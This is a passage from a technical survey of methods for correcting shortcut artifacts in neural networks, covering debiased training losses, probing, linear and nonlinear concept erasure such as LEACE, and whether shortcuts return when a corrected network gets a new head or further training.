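where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak model and the main network give to the correct label. With $\gamma=2$, an example that the weak model gets right with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one to which it gives a probability of 0.3 has a weight of 0.49. The main network therefore learns mostly from examples that the artifact does not explain.

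The artifact is again word overlap, which in the training data usually means that the second sentence follows from the first. The last column of the table gives accuracy on the HANS test's adversarial pairs, in which the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow.

| Training method | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy on adversarial pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
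| Product of experts | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

All of these corrections improved the predictions even as the overlap became easier to decode. Strengthening the correction by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 increased the compression further. The compression of nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, mostly changed little, so the representations had not just become richer overall.

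The pattern had exceptions. On SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, confidence regularisation lowered the compression of the overlap labels from 4.6 to 4.2 but still raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%. On the first dataset, some corrections made another artifact, the presence of negative words, more decodable without improving the predictions.

### Corrections that made it harder to decode

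Orgad and Belinkov (2022) obtained the opposite result with nearly the same loss in *BLIND*. They trained BERT to classify the sentiment of tweets and to infer people's occupations from their biographies. The unwanted attribute was whether the author wrote in African American English in the first task, and gender in the second. They replaced the weak model with a detector that receives the main network's representation. One version of the detector predicts the demographic attribute. The other, BLIND, needs no demographic labels and predicts whether the main network will classify the example correctly, on the assumption that easily predicted successes tend to involve shortcuts. Both versions reduce an example's weight when the detector is confident and correct.

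As $\gamma$ increased, the demographic attribute became harder to decode from BERT, although the results for individual values of $\gamma$ were noisy. This happened in both tasks and with both detectors, so the network encoded less about gender and dialect even when the training procedure had no access to those labels.

Lyu and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using the probing method of Mendelson and Belinkov on the same kinds of artifact. They again found that three corrections based on a weak model made the overlap easier to decode. They then added a contrastive loss, which acts on the representation itself. It pulls together examples that share a label but differ in the artifact, and pushes apart examples that have similar artifacts but different labels. Compression fell from 3.29 to 2.79, and accuracy on HANS rose from 61.2% to 68.3%, the largest improvement among the methods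 they compared. Accuracy on ordinary test data did not fall.

### Replacing a hundred coordinates

Editing a representation directly does not necessarily make the artifact harder to decode. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) re-tested a method that edits the embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method finds the 100 of 512 coordinates that best predict an attribute, such as the gender of the person in a photograph, and replaces each with a neutral constant. Zhao and colleagues then fitted new linear probes.

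| Attribute | Probe accuracy before (%) | Probe accuracy after (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.66 | 94.04 | 50.0 |
| Race, seven groups | 71.44 | 70.86 | 14.3 |
| Age, nine groups | 60.23 | 59.61 | 11.1 |

Replacing a fifth of the embedding lowered the probes' scores by less than one percentage point, because the other coordinates carried nearly the same information. Reusing an old probe that depended mostly on the replaced coordinates could have made the edit look successful, because that probe would have lost much of its input.

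Zhao and colleagues also removed whole directions one after another, as in amnesic probing. Removing one direction lowered the gender probe's accuracy only to 92.86%, removing five lowered it to 67.66%, and removing ten lowered it to 59.25%. A correction that removes a single CAV may therefore leave an artifact mostly decodable. Attributes can share directions. Removing ten directions for race lowered the gender probe's accuracy to 68.32%, so a fall in one probe's accuracy may be a side effect of a correction that targeted something else.

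### Why the results disagree

Orgad and Belinkov suggest that the results differ because Mendelson and Belinkov modelled the artifact explicitly, while they used demographics or success as a proxy. This explanation is not very convincing. One of Orgad and Belinkov's detectors predicts the demographic attribute directly, and using it still made the attribute harder to decode. The largest increase in the overlap's decodability came with a weak model that was given no description of the artifact. It was trained only on the ordinary task and had too little capacity to learn it well.

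A more plausible difference is what determines an example's weight. For Mendelson and Belinkov, the weight depends on whether a separate model can predict the label, which the main network cannot change by altering its representation. For Orgad and Belinkov, it depends on what a detector can extract from the main network's current representation, so training shifts towards examples that reveal gender less clearly. This need not remove gender from the representation, since the detector's loss does not train the main network, but it reduces the training pressure to sharpen the encoding of gender.

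The relation between the artifact and the label may matter too. Product of experts trains the main network so that its log probabilities, added to those of the weak model, fit the labels. With two labels and a perfect fit, the main network's log odds are therefore

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(y=1\mid s)}{P(y=-1\mid s)},$$

where $s$ is the artifact. In the earlier band-aid model, the core feature and the band-aid are independent once the diagnosis is fixed. The full log odds are $\frac{2}{\sigma^2}c+(\ln 9)s$, the weak model supplies $(\ln 9)s$, and the main network is left with $\frac{2}{\sigma^2}c$. It does not need to encode the band-aid.

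Now suppose the band-aid adds nothing to the prediction once $c$ is known. The full log odds then depend on $c$ alone, so the main network has to produce some function of $c$, minus $(\ln 9)s$, which it can do only if it encodes the band-aid. Word overlap may be closer to this second case, since sentences with the same words often have related meanings, and someone who understands both sentences learns nothing more from the overlap. The correction would then reward the network for encoding the overlap in order to subtract it.

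Such a network would treat overlap as evidence that the second sentence does not follow. This would raise its accuracy on the adversarial pairs of Mendelson and Belinkov, where the second sentence never follows. Part of the improvement from 38.9% to 74.0% could therefore come from the network using the artifact in reverse rather than no longer using it. Measuring accuracy on pairs with overlap where the second sentence does follow would help distinguish these explanations.

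Lyu and colleagues show that the type of artifact cannot fully explain how decodability changes after correction. With the same network and artifact, decodability rose under losses that only reweighted examples or adjusted predictions, and fell under a loss that also reshaped the representation.

### What a re-probe can validate

Re-probing is the right way to test a claim that a correction has removed an artifact from the representation. It refuted that claim for the replacement of CLIP's coordinates, and it can also show that a removal was only partial. After the contrastive training of Lyu and colleagues, a probe still detected word overlap with 85.35% accuracy, down from 88.84%. Mendelson and Belinkov measured 77.4% in a pretrained BERT that had never been trained on the task. The contrastive loss seems to have undone some of what fine-tuning added, but far from all of it.

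Similar probe scores before and after a correction are informative only if the backbone has changed, and even then the probes' directions may differ. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) reports that probes on a vision transformer performed about as well before fine-tuning as after it. To compare the directions as well, it tracks the angle between them from layer to layer.

A re-probe cannot establish how well a correction changed the predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated the increase in robustness with the artifact's compression for seven combinations of artifact and dataset. Six of the correlations were positive, the highest at 0.757, and one was −0.257. Each was calculated from only six to eight networks, too few for any to be statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. The correlations are enough to reject the assumption that better predictions require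 a less decodable artifact, but they do not support ranking corrections by decodability in either direction.

Lower decodability also does not guarantee fairer predictions. In the occupation task, BLIND made gender harder to decode from BERT, and some measures of bias improved. But the typical gap between how often the network correctly recognised men's and women's occupations was 0.136 before correction and 0.137 after.

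## Erasing the artifact from the representation

Deleting the artifact from the representation seems to prevent both a probe from decoding it and the head from using it, since the head can only use what the representation contains. However, replacing a hundred of CLIP's coordinates did not delete gender. What does it take to reduce a probe to chance accuracy, and does the network then stop using the artifact?

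### Removing one direction after another

Early attempts at erasure targeted word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. A method from 2016 computed a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then removed it from the vector of every word that should be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender before the edit and sorted their edited vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean for 92.5% of them, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%. The edit had made "nurse" equally distant from "he" and "she", but "nurse" still lay near "receptionist" and "caregiver", because removing one direction barely changes the distances between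 most words.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removes many directions from the representation and uses linear classifiers to find them. Its method is iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar and colleagues used for amnesic probing. Each round trains a new linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects every representation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors at right angles to its weight vector.

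After 35 rounds of removing learned gender directions from word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions from hand-picked word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%. But a network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this because the method only targets linear classifiers.

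### The equal-means theorem

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found the exact condition for linear erasure. No linear probe can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the mean representation is the same for every value of the concept. For an artifact that is present ($t=1$) or absent ($t=0$), the condition is

$$\boldsymbol\mu_1=\boldsymbol\mu_0,\qquad \boldsymbol\mu_t=\mathbb E[\mathbf a(x)\mid t].$$

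To see why equal means are enough, consider a linear probe with score $\mathbf w^\top\mathbf a+b$. For a convex loss, such as the log loss, the average loss over a group of images is at least the loss at the group's average score (Jensen's inequality). If both groups have the same mean $\mathbf a$, they also have the same average score, and a probe that always outputs this score has an average loss no higher than the original probe's.

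To see why equal means are necessary, start from the best constant guess, which gives the artifact its overall frequency $p$. The gradient of the average log loss with respect to the probe's weights is

$$\mathbb E[(p-t)\,\mathbf a(x)]=-p(1-p)(\boldsymbol\mu_1-\boldsymbol\mu_0).$$

If the means differ, the gradient is not zero, and a small step along their difference lowers the loss. A projection therefore achieves linear erasure only if it removes the pattern-CAV, which is the difference of the means.

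### Projecting out a CAV

Suppose we project out a CAV $\mathbf h$ of length one whose angle with the difference of the means, $\boldsymbol\delta=\boldsymbol\mu_1-\boldsymbol\mu_0$, is $\theta$. The length that survives is

$$\lVert\boldsymbol\delta-(\mathbf h^\top\boldsymbol\delta)\,\mathbf h\rVert=\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}.$$

The difference disappears completely only if the two directions align exactly. With a cosine of 0.6 between them, 80% of it remains, and a new linear probe will detect it. A cosine of 0.6 is realistic, since Dreyer and colleagues measured lower values for classifier-based CAVs in VGG-16. P-ClArC with such a CAV would leave most of the artifact's linear trace.

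Projecting out even a good CAV can leave a usable trace of the artifact. Suppose a linear probe separates two spherical Gaussians with an AUROC of 0.90. If the CAV has a cosine of 0.6 with the difference between their means, projecting it out lowers the AUROC of a refitted probe only to 0.85. With a cosine of 0.95, the AUROC falls to 0.66.

The same arithmetic suggests why iterative nullspace projection takes so many rounds. If each new classifier had a cosine of 0.6 with the difference that remained, 11% of its original length would remain after ten rounds, whereas a single projection along the difference itself would remove all of it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that one such projection erased gender from word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. The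 number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to how many dimensions a concept occupies. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) points out that an invertible change of coordinates preserves all linear scores but changes the angles on which the projections depend.

### The smallest sufficient edit

Many edits equalise the means, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, among all affine edits. For an artifact that is present or absent, it is

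$$\mathbf a'=\mathbf a-\boldsymbol\delta\,\frac{\boldsymbol\delta^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf a-\boldsymbol\mu)}{\boldsymbol\delta^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta},$$

where $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ are the overall mean and covariance of the activations. The edit moves each image along the pattern-CAV $\boldsymbol\delta$, by an amount that depends on $\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta$, the weight vector of a linear classifier for the artifact. It thus combines the direction in which the artifact moves the activations with the direction that best detects it.

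In the two-neuron layer from earlier, a band-aid moves the activations along $(1,0)$, and $(1,-1)$ detects it regardless of brightness. Projecting out $(1,0)$ fixes the first neuron at a constant, which also deletes the brightness information in that neuron. LEACE subtracts only the band-aid's contribution and leaves the brightness. If half of the images have a band-aid and brightness has a variance of 1, the mean squared change is 1.25 for the projection and 0.25 for LEACE.

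The difference in the number of dimensions removed is larger for concepts with many values. Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

### Removing the diagnosis instead

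Nullspace projection depends on its probes, and Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can put weight on the diagnosis even when the band-aid alone would suffice. In the earlier example with four points, the first coordinate encodes the band-aid and the second the diagnosis, but the probe's direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, so nullspace projection removes a mix of the two.

| Image | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
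|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, band-aid | $(1,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Malignant, band-aid | $(3,-1)$ | $(2,-2)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Malignant, no band-aid | $(-1,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Benign, no band-aid | $(-3,1)$ | $(-2,2)$ | $(0,0)$ |

The first round gives a benign and a malignant image the same representation, yet the band-aid remains partly decodable. A head that used only the second coordinate now outputs $(a_2-a_1)/2$ in terms of the original activations, so the edit has made a head that ignored band-aids depend on them. The second round removes all remaining information. Projecting out the difference of the means, $(4,0)$, would have removed the band-aid information and left the diagnosis intact.

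Kumar and colleagues found both kinds of damage in practice. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so they could not have learned to use it, and then applied nullspace projection. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%). Stopping early did not help. When length and label agreed on 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop at the seventh round, and by then changing the sentence length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. On a dataset of sentence pairs, where the concept was the presence of negative words, accuracy fell to chance in every setting except the one where concept and label were uncorrelated.

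Adversarial removal, which trains the representation so that a probe cannot recover the concept from it, was no more reliable. On the sentence pairs it reduced the network's dependence on negative words but did not end it, and on two sets of tweets it made no significant difference. The probe's accuracy fell to about the level possible from the task label alone. Its accuracy would be the same if the concept had been removed completely, so it could not be used to detect the failure.

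Using a better direction to represent the artifact helps but does not guarantee success. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalised a bird classifier's sensitivity to the background. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when they used a difference of means as the background direction and about 80% when they used a logistic probe's direction, although they computed both from the same balanced images.

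*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which erasure gave lower accuracy than no correction. The experiment used frozen CLIP features of UrbanCars images, which have two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. For a linear classifier on these features, projecting out directions derived from text descriptions of both shortcuts lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.71% to 20.97% and average accuracy from 81.18% to 76.61%. The two directions had a cosine of 0.58, so removing one alone would leave 81% of the other's length, and Mertia and colleagues suggest that the classifier shifts to what remains. Another possible explanation, based on the equal-means theorem, is that a direction derived from text may not match the difference of the means in the images.

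### Erased but still used

If linear erasure succeeds, the output of a linear head has no covariance with the artifact, but adding the artifact to an image can still change the output.

The two-feature model, with core feature $c$ and band-aid feature $s=\pm1$, shows how. On its biased images the difference of the means is $(1.6,2)$. Any affine edit that removes this difference leaves at most one number for the head to use:

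$$c-0.8\,s .$$

The number averages zero both with and without a band-aid, so the erasure is complete by the theorem's standard. But adding a band-aid lowers the number by 1.6, and a head that uses it treats band-aids as evidence of malignancy, the same faulty rule that RR-ClArC produced with a biased CAV. The head's accuracy is 55.9% where diagnosis and band-aid agree and 90.9% where they disagree.

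*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the conflict is general. Suppose the artifact correlates with the diagnosis, and the representation still carries a linear signal of the diagnosis after the artifact is linearly erased. The representation must then also carry a linear signal of the artifact among images with the same diagnosis. The diagnosis signal alone would make the average output differ between images with and without the artifact. Erasure requires these averages to be equal, so images with the same diagnosis must differ in the opposite direction, depending on whether they have the artifact.

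They observed the effect in 19,237 chest X-rays, where the diagnosis was a collapsed lung and the artifact was a chest tube, which treats the condition. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives AUROCs for features from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. Treated and untreated cases are both compared with images that show neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

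| | Unedited | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Treated cases only | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Untreated cases only | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones, as the two-feature model predicts. The last column shows He and colleagues' variant, which equalises the means within each diagnosis. It preserved most of the diagnostic signal and left the tube about as decodable within a diagnosis as LEACE did. In the two-feature model, the variant removes exactly $s$. A linear probe on the biased images could still beat chance afterwards, but only by detecting the diagnosis.

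The evidence on images that show a tube but no collapsed lung is thin, because each test set has only 34 of them. In CelebA, most pairs of attributes were only weakly correlated, and the variant's advantage appeared mainly among the most strongly correlated pairs.

Differences within groups also explain why refitting a classifier's head after erasure can undo part of the benefit. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the linear head on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158 and improved accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.1%. LEACE had equalised the mean representations of men and women over all biographies, but not within each profession, where the gap arises.

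Choosing the class with the highest score is a nonlinear step, so a network's decisions can differ between images with and without a band-aid even when its average output is the same for both. Suppose that a positive output means benign. With a band-aid, the output is 1 on three quarters of the images and −3 on the rest. Without one, it is −1 on three quarters and 3 on the rest. Both averages are zero, but the network classifies 75% of the images with a band-aid as benign and only 25% of those without.

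*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that if no thresholded linear probe can detect the artifact, the decisions of a two-class linear head cannot reveal it. This condition is stricter than requiring images with and without the artifact to have the same mean representation. Even when it holds, the decisions of a linear head with more classes can reveal the artifact. For example, if images with a band-aid lie at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the others at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, a linear head with four diagnoses can assign a different one to each point, and the predicted diagnosis then reveals exactly which images contain a band-aid.

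### How later layers rebuild the artifact

A deeper head has more ways to recover the artifact, such as multiplying two features from which a linear probe can't recover it. A difference in variance is also enough for recovery. Suppose an activation is Gaussian with mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1 without a band-aid and 2 with one. The means are equal, so no linear probe works. But two rectified linear units can compute the activation's absolute value, whose mean is 0.80 without a band-aid and 1.60 with one. Because these means differ, the equal-means theorem implies that a linear probe on the next layer can detect the band-aid, with an AUROC of 0.70 from this value alone.

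Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2, a vision transformer, while training all its layers on Waterbirds images whose backgrounds always matched the bird. At that layer, a refitted linear probe detected the background with an AUROC of 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. The mean activations for land and water backgrounds were equal, but the activations for each still varied in different directions. Within two layers, a linear probe could detect the background again.

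In 2023, Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. The DINOv2 experiment suggests that it can. To keep later layers from recovering the concept, they also proposed applying LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations already changed by the earlier edits. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. Removing a concept may therefore greatly worsen the predictions of a model that relies on it.

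Nonlinear traces also remain in frozen encoders. He et al. applied LEACE to face attributes in CelebA, using 85 attribute pairs and four encoders. On the images used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On images of other people, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. An auditor using only linear probes would have missed nearly all of the remaining information.

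### Erasure against nonlinear probes

A nonlinear classifier can still recover a concept from representations whose mean is the same for every value of the concept. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim to prevent this by minimising a measure of dependence, which sums the squared covariances between many nonlinear functions of the representation and the concept. For a rich enough family of functions, this measure is zero only if the representation and the concept are statistically independent. They train a series of encoders that lower the measure while preserving information about the task. In their tests, earlier nonlinear methods left gender partly recoverable from representations of biographies. Their method kept more task performance at each level of erasure, and erasure reduced performance less for representations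 from more capable language models.

Other methods discard dimensions or leave a little of the concept recoverable. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became steadily harder to recover as the edit kept fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested erased biographies with three kinds of nonlinear probe. The probes predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender, and still predicted professions with 73.3% to 75.4% accuracy. On one set of tweets, more of the concept remained recoverable, up to 7.2 points above the baseline.

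Failed probes do not prove that the representation is independent of the artifact, since another kind of probe might succeed. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

On biased data, making the representation independent of the artifact would not stop the network from using the artifact. He et al. prove that a representation which is independent of the artifact but still informative about a correlated diagnosis must depend on the artifact among images with the same diagnosis. Fitting the eraser within each diagnosis, or on balanced images, avoids this conflict, but both require examples of the artifact in every class. In the skin images of Nauta et al., no malignant lesion has a patch, so there is no mean for malignant images with patches, and the eraser cannot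 equalise the means within that class until patches are pasted into some of its images.

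## When the shortcut returns

Erasing an artifact completely is difficult and can make diagnosis less accurate, so many corrected networks still encode it. The leftover encoding may be a risk if the network is later trained further. For example, a hospital may fit a new head to its own records, or a developer may resume training on new images. If the new data are biased, the network could start using the artifact again, even if the correction worked perfectly at first.

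### Why a new head can bring it back

In the two-feature model, with core feature $c$ and band-aid feature $s=\pm1$, the corrected head has weights $(1,0)$. Suppose someone freezes the backbone and trains this head further on the original data, where band-aid and diagnosis agree on 90% of the images. As the weight on $s$ rises from zero, the average log loss falls at the rate

$$0.8\;\mathbb E[1-p],$$

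where $p$ is the probability that the head gives to the correct diagnosis, and 0.8 is the average of $ys$. The rate is positive unless the head is already certain of every correct diagnosis, so training raises the weight. It stops when the output equals the log odds, $\frac{2}{\sigma^2}c+(\ln 9)s$, which is a multiple of the uncorrected head's $c+2s$. Accuracy on images where band-aid and diagnosis disagree drops from 77.1% to 22.9%, exactly where it was before the correction. A head that starts from random weights ends in the same place, because the loss has only one minimum.

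A probe's accuracy does not show how much harm this does. With a cleaner core feature, say $\sigma^2=0.2$ instead of 1.82, the new head still gives $s$ a weight of $\ln 9$, and adding a band-aid still shifts the log odds by 4.4. But the head now classifies 96% of the disagreeing images correctly, because the core feature usually outweighs the band-aid. The scale of the band-aid feature also affects how quickly the shortcut returns. Dividing $s$ by ten leaves a fully trained probe at 100%, but it makes the gradient for the weight ten times smaller and gives each unit of weight a tenth of the effect on the output, so gradient descent needs about a hundred times as many steps to bring the shortcut back.

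In *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) observed a head learning such a correlation in a network that predicted income. The representation separated men from women, and standard training led the head to associate men's representations with high incomes. Their correction freezes the encoder and retrains the head on the average, $\tfrac12(\mathbf a_1+\mathbf a_2)$, of the representations of a man and a woman with the same label. If someone later replaces that head with one trained in the standard way, the new head starts from the same features as the original.

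### Gender in occupation prediction

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested how well corrections last when a network is given a new head. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict occupations from short biographies. For each profession, they computed how much more often the network predicted it correctly for women than for men, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the profession. A high correlation means the network is correct more often for women in mostly female professions and for men in mostly male ones.

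Orgad and colleagues corrected the network by changing its training data in one of three ways. Subsampling discards biographies until each profession has as many men as women, and oversampling repeats biographies to reach the same balance. Scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words such as "she" and "husband". They then froze each corrected network and trained a new head on the original, biased biographies. They also used description-length probes to measure how easily gender could be decoded.

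| Backbone fine-tuned on | Compression of gender labels | Correlation, original head | Correlation, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled biographies | 8.5 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled biographies | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed biographies | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| No biographies | 10.1 | – | 0.84 |

Subsampling lowered the correlation by far the most, but most of that improvement disappeared under a new head. It had left gender about as decodable as before. Scrubbing made gender the least decodable and its result changed least under a new head, but it had barely lowered the correlation. The two corrections ended with about the same correlation, although compression was twice as high after subsampling as after scrubbing.

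Other measures favour scrubbing more clearly. One measures how much the true professions of men and women differ when the network assigns them the same profession. Under the new head, this difference rose from 1.2 to 8.4 with subsampling, close to the uncorrected network's 9.7, but only from 4.9 to 5.2 with scrubbing.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that compression can reveal a superficial correction. In a regression across networks, compression explained 5% of the variance in the total recognition gap before they replaced the heads and 45% afterwards. With another language model, DeBERTa, the figures were 0% and 20%. For the gap in false positives, however, the share fell from 35% to 5%. The networks also came from only four versions of the training data, so the regression largely compares four points.

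The last row of the table matters for the latent-risk argument because this RoBERTa had never been fine-tuned on biographies and so had never learned the shortcut. Even so, a head trained on the biased data gave the highest correlation of all, while a head trained on subsampled data gave 0.16 with the same features. General-purpose features that encode gender were therefore enough for the shortcut to appear, without any remnant of an earlier one, and the head's training data determined whether it used them.

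The shortcut does not always return in full. In a second task, the network had to work out which person a pronoun referred to. Orgad and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of the training examples, which cut the difference in score between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. Training a new head on the original data raised the difference only to 3.7. Adding the swapped copies had also lowered the compression of gender, from 2.0 to 1.5.

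### The biased-head test on CelebA

The biased-head test freezes a corrected backbone, trains a new head on the original biased data and measures worst-group accuracy again. Deng and colleagues applied it to ResNet-18 networks trained on CelebA's hair-colour task, with its gender shortcut. They tested six training methods, including group DRO and deep feature reweighting, each with and without a regulariser of their own. The regulariser penalises the distance between the mean representations of men and women within each class:

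$$L_{\text{inv}}=\frac1C\sum_{y}\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol\mu(y,1)-\boldsymbol\mu(y,0)\rVert^2}{d},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $d$ the number of features, and the second argument of $\boldsymbol\mu$ marks the gender.

In a separate experiment, the finished networks went back to standard training on the biased data for 30 epochs. The first three columns of the table give worst-group accuracy.

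| | Original head (%) | New biased head (%) | After 30 more epochs (%) | Gender probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.9 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 93.2 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 80.6 | 42.2 | 43.7 | 91.9 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 40.7 | 42.6 | 92.5 |
| Standard training, regularised | 54.6 | 44.6 | 42.6 | 80.0 |
| Deep feature reweighting, regularised | 81.9 | 44.4 | 63.5 | 67.5 |
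| Group DRO, regularised | 88.0 | 64.1 | 44.4 | 72.2 |

The result for deep feature reweighting is unsurprising, since its backbone comes from standard training. Group DRO could have changed the backbone, but its worst-group accuracy still fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, almost the same as for standard training. New heads trained on balanced images scored between 79.6% and 84.4% on all twelve backbones, so the core feature was still present.

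The regularised networks are an exception to the pattern so far, in which the shortcut returns wherever gender is still decodable. Gender was less decodable with deep feature reweighting than with group DRO (67.5% against 72.2%), yet the score on the biased-head test was also lower (44.4% against 64.1%). Across all twelve backbones, probe accuracy and the biased-head score have a correlation of −0.76, but this mostly reflects the difference between networks with and without the regulariser. Among the six regularised networks the correlation is −0.58, which could easily arise by chance with so few points.

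A better core feature might explain part of the difference, as in the two-feature model. With a balanced head, the regularised group DRO backbone reached 84.4% and the other 79.8%, though training runs can differ by that much.

Continued training reversed the order. The regularised group DRO network, the best on the biased-head test, fell to 44.4%, while regularised deep feature reweighting kept 63.5%. A frozen backbone preserves the regulariser's effect, but when training resumes without the regulariser, the backbone can move the means for men and women apart again. This would explain the group DRO result but not the deep feature reweighting result. The 63.5% is also uncertain, because it is a mean over three runs with a standard deviation of 12.7 points, which gives a standard error of 7.3. All the other networks, regularised or not, ended between 40.9% and 46.9%.

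Deng and colleagues used three runs per setting and did no significance tests. Their probe scores are raw accuracies, not corrected for class frequency or label confounding. A new head may also do worse because of how it was optimised, or because the backbone carries less information about hair. They therefore treat the biased-head test as a stress test, and do not take the fall from 86.3% to 40.7% as proof that group DRO's original head used gender.

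### Revived or learned again

When a shortcut comes back, the network may have kept the old computation or learned the shortcut again from the biased data. Comparing the network with one that never had the shortcut helps distinguish these explanations.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made such comparisons with small transformers in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained a network to count letters, mostly the letter *a*, then fine-tuned it to count *b* in strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so it could answer correctly by counting *a* and adding one. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, the network no longer gave the number of *a*s, but a linear probe could still recover it. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old answers. Jain and colleagues call such a small, localised change a "wrapper" around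 the old capability.

The network was also trained again on its original task, a step called reverse fine-tuning. It counted *a* perfectly after about 3,000 steps. A control network that had originally learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to do the same.

A second experiment used language models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they trained a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for two models that started from the same level and were fine-tuned in the same way, but at different learning rates.

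| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuned model (%) | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Second fine-tuned model (%) | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Control (%) | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The fine-tuned models relearned faster than the control, so they had kept something it lacked, but the control had caught up after 3,000 steps. Even a model with no leftover capability can therefore learn it with enough training. These are small models, and a capability such as writing twists is not an artifact. The closest parallel in artifact correction is a correction to the head alone.

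Later work on class unlearning, which aims to make a classifier forget a whole class, shows how much the control matters. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that trains a network on random labels for one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network then recognised none of that class's test images, but a new linear probe on its features recognised 92.5% of them. That figure alone would overstate how much the network had retained, because a probe on a network trained from the start without the class still recognised 77.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the probe scored higher on the network that had never seen the class (85.2%) than on the one that had supposedly forgotten it (79.0%).

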